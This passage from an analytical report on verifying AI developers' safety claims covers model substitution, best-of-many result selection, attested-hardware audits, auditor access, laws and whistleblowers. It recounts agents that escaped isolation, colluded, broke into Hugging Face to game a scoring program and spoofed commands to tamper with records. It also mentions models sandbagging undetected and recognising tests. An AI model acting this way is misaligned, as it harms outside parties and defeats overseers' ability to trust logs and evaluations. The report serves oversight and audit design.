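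Even perfect compliance would not guarantee honest reasoning. Redwood's reviewer notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also affect how it reasons, and that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on unwanted behavior. Either effect might matter more than the accidental grading did.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Most evidence on model substitution comes from commercial services, where the usual motive is to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises one model but answers with a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. The customer sees only the answers. A developer under a safety rule might similarly get a cautious model approved and then sell a more capable one.

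*AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier study that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models because their answers were distributed differently from those of the advertised model. Some of the flagged providers may have been honest. A provider may add its own standing instructions to every request, and *AgentProv* warns that this alone can cause a text-based test to flag an honest provider.

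AgentProv instead puts a model in situations where it must choose a software tool, and compares how often it picks each tool with how often a trusted copy does. It told the two models apart in all 630 pairs tested. But it needs the trusted copy, so a regulator would have to keep a copy of a secret model or run the comparison somewhere the developer accepts.

A provider that uses the substitute for only some requests is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) assumes each request goes to the substitute with probability $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 1 per cent, about three of 300 answers come from the substitute, and the average answer hardly changes. Because honest providers run the same model in different ways, *API-TAIL* also requires a test's false-alarm rate to be at most 10 per cent for each honest service, in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. At that limit, an auditor who tested 31 honest services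 would wrongly accuse about three of them, which is too many to justify penalties but might be acceptable for deciding whom to investigate.

A provider may also try to hide the substitution, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that differences between related models can be subtle and easy to obscure. A provider that can recognise the auditor's questions can also use the approved model for those alone, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

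In a better check, the developer would give the verifier a hash of the approved model's weights before testing, and commit to its traffic as it serves users. The verifier would then pick real answers at random and rerun them with the committed weights, as described earlier. The verifier judges each answer separately, so a small $\rho$ is less of a problem, and the developer can't know in advance which answers the verifier will choose.

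A hash of the model's weights changes if the developer alters even one weight, so the hash can't distinguish a harmless correction from dangerous retraining. A rule would have to say which updates need new tests, and a developer that updates its model every week would either test constantly or want exemptions. Each exemption would give the developer a chance to change the model after approval.

### Reporting only the best result

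The Leaderboard Illusion found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they didn't want to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. The published scores can all be genuine and still biased, because the company chooses which ones to publish.

Luck alone can make this very effective. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a safety test. If the developer makes 27 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is

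$$1 - 0.95^{27} \approx 75\%.$$

Even if all 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high.

A developer can't train directly on the questions in a held-out test, because it never sees them. But it can still use the scores to choose which version of the model to keep. To limit this, the verifier would have to cap the number of attempts and publish all the results, or retest the chosen version once on fresh questions. It would also have to ask about tests that the developer ran alone. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. The review might reveal important behaviour that those tests don't cover.

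Outsiders can repeat some measurements. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitorability tests, although some of the tests rely on private data. Publishing a test also makes it easier for a developer to train for it, so a verifier would want to keep some questions secret.

### Tests inside attested hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a way for a developer and an auditor to run a test together without showing each other their secrets. The method uses a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected hardware described earlier.

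1. The environment starts from a published software image, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement that the key belongs to that image.
2. The developer checks the statement, then encrypts its model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the test program and questions.
3. The environment hashes the model, program and questions, runs the test in isolation and produces a single overall score.
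4. It signs the hashes together with the score and publishes them in a public log.
5. When someone later uses the model, another protected environment checks that its hash matches the log. It can then sign each answer, linking it to the model, the user's prompt and the score.

The design therefore protects against substitution as well as altered scores, as long as users reach the model through such an environment. It can also support held-out tests because the questions stay encrypted.

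The prototype ran on CPUs rented from Amazon. It used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, and 500 prompts from each of three tests. The table compares this setup with an uncompressed version of the model on an unprotected GPU.

| | Protected, compressed | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
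| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The protected version cost about 48 times as much per token as running the model unprotected on a GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times covers only the switch from a GPU to ordinary processors, and protection roughly doubled that. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of about five times with GPUs that support protected computing, though models too large for one GPU would remain a problem.

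The proposed solution to limited memory is for the environment to compress the model and certify that the small version came from the large one. The developer could then test the small version and deploy the large one. This seems risky for a safety rule because the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on the knowledge test, and a large model might have a dangerous ability that its compressed version lacks.

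The parties also have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the result it trusts. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

If all this works, the certificate establishes that a particular model produced a particular score on a particular test, but not that the model is safe. The developer may have trained it on similar questions or tried many versions outside the protected environment first. The test may also measure the wrong thing. For instance, a low rate of toxic answers is little evidence about whether a model would help with a cyberattack.

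The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI says such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. With Astra, testers showed that a model instructed to underperform could do so without detection. A protected environment would still certify such a model's low score on a test of dangerous abilities.

Training records could help with some of these problems. If the developer has committed to a training record, the record's final checkpoint should have the same hash as the model in the certificate. The verifier could then search the training data for the test questions and check whether any reward depended on a monitor's readings. It would still need other tests to find out whether the model had deliberately underperformed.

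## Do present audits and laws give outsiders readings that developers cannot edit?

An outsider who wants to check training records or test scores usually has to get them from the developer. Auditors and some regulators can now ask for much more than companies publish, but no public audit so far has had a complete record that the developer had no chance to edit. How close an arrangement comes depends on four questions:

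1. Who chooses what to measure, and over what period?
2. Who holds the measuring instrument and the raw data?
3. Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it?
4. Who decides what the auditor may publish?

An auditor can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a charity that takes no money from a developer may still learn little if the developer chooses which data the charity sees.

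### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how an automated program would score their work. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

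OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, and it agreed on seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases, and OpenAI requested the seventh. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The dates also excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

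OpenAI held the raw data, and the investigators could request datasets but could not search the company's systems themselves. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning. When the investigators reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for the message board's name.

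They then checked for gaps by drawing 100 random messages from a copy of the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good check because a transcript missing from one dataset leaves unexplained messages in the other. But OpenAI supplied both datasets, so the check could not reveal anything removed from both.

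The agents could also have altered the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained "spoofed" actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. In one test, a command that should have returned REAL returned SPOOFTEST. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. Agents had also gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it. In this case the monitored AI had its own reason to tamper, which was to fool the scoring program, whereas proposals for monitoring usually assume that only the operator has a reason.

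Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of them. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators found no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed them. An openly available model could have repeated part of the work on OpenAI's premises, without any transcript leaving them.

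METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It can afford to refuse fees, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It depends more on invitations from developers, who can decline to invite an auditor back even if they have no power to dismiss it. The investigators say they worried about discouraging developers from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

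OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. The investigators could still state whether important material was missing. The investigation took six days on site. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

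### What became of "employee-like access"

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access."

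Anthropic announced its first such arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. OpenAI announced narrower agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of these arrangements.

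| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material relevant to four agreed claims | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for security, feasibility or intellectual property | OpenAI decides on requests for more |
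| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

METR's position at Anthropic looks clearly stronger than Transluce's at OpenAI, though no damaging finding has tested it yet. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its agreement would also have kept most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face attack from being published, because about 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This offers some protection, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review.

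METR's assessment at OpenAI will also be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to an OpenAI footnote cited in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI told the US broadcaster NPR, whose report Boise State Public Radio republished, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

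Evaluators' financial ties to the developers are a problem at both companies. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. At OpenAI, Goodfire will report mainly to the company's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI provides its computing and must approve its staff.

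Even limited outside access is better than relying on figures that a company produces alone. In September, Anthropic used its R&D Automation Index to estimate that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August. Anthropic chose the measure, held the records, published the result and, as it acknowledged, used its own models to rate the tasks. The figure may well be right, and an outsider could test it by drawing a random sample of the tasks and having people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings.

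### What the laws require

A law can let a regulator choose the measurement without the developer's permission. The EU AI Act comes closest to this. Developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. If a developer refuses, or supplies incorrect or misleading information, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

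The Commission still receives most of its evidence from the developer, which could falsify records even though the Act punishes this. Access to a model also doesn't include the right to search the developer's offices or servers. And the Commission must protect trade secrets, which limits what the public will learn.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mainly on reports that large developers write about themselves. The state can sue over missing reports or false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties would have little effect on a company that spends billions on computing, although a public finding that it had lied might. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with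 a state agency, a rule that concerns who may audit more than what auditors may see.

The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed on 29 September 2026 is voluntary. It encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026), but a company that dislikes an auditor's scrutiny can choose another. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its November agreements towards the accord.

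ITPro also reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Lawsuits are slow and begin after the harm, but a court, unlike the voluntary auditors, can order a company to hand over internal messages and order its staff to testify under oath.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and unannounced visits

People can reveal things that nobody thought to record, such as why a manager chose a setting, whether a second set of records exists, or which question an auditor has failed to ask.

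Interviews added to what the Hugging Face investigation could learn from its data. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, which was outside the period the data covered. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. The investigators couldn't follow this up because the causes in training were outside the investigation's scope.

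Interviews can mislead an auditor because staff may misremember, know only their own part of the project, have a grievance, or repeat what the company has told them. The auditor therefore needs to interview several people separately and compare their accounts with records.

OpenAI's present terms make this difficult. NPR reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read the company's internal chat. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. A confirmation rule guards against publishing rumours, but the approved list seems much harder to defend, since the company may leave off the employees with the most to say.

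Employees' fear of losing their jobs may limit what auditors learn more than any formal rule does. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would deprive auditors of evidence, whoever is right about the dismissals.

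OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* recognises employees' right to report to government agencies and offers an anonymous reporting line. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators among these recipients, so an employee who reports to an evaluator may have less protection than one who reports to the government.

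Unannounced visits would let inspectors look at machines and records before anyone could prepare them. They could find an undeclared cable, count the chips or compare the jobs that are running with the declared ones. Suppose a site runs prohibited work on one day in ten and an inspector would always recognise it. Ten visits on random days would catch it with a probability of

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx65\%,$$

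and 22 visits would raise this to 90 per cent. But an operator can stop a program in the time it takes an inspector to pass through security. A visit is therefore most useful when it is combined with records that the operator could not change that morning, such as hashes already held by the verifier. Embedded evaluators have a different advantage, since they are in the building on ordinary days, but the company knows when they are there.

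### Trade secrets and security

Developers have serious reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that reviewers often need the same information to judge a model's risks, which is why redactions cause disputes.

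An auditor also gives attackers another place to steal from. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes automatic alerts, regular reviews of who has access, and security tests at least once a year. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole a key for using public models and another in which attackers probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Keeping the data on the developer's premises, as the embedded arrangements do, reduces this risk but leaves the developer in control of the machines the auditor uses.

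Some tests can be run without either side revealing its secrets to the other. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI, an auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini inside protected hardware, similar to the attestable audits discussed earlier. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. This largely answers the trade-secret objection to testing a model, but it would not help an auditor who needs to read training records or talk to staff. The public learned little about Gemini's safety because AVERI gave its results to Google in confidence and published no score.

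Developers also want time to fix problems before an auditor announces them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, lists this among the principles that OpenAI published in September. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that others could exploit, as long as the delay has a fixed end date. Otherwise, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report until the model it concerns is no longer in use.
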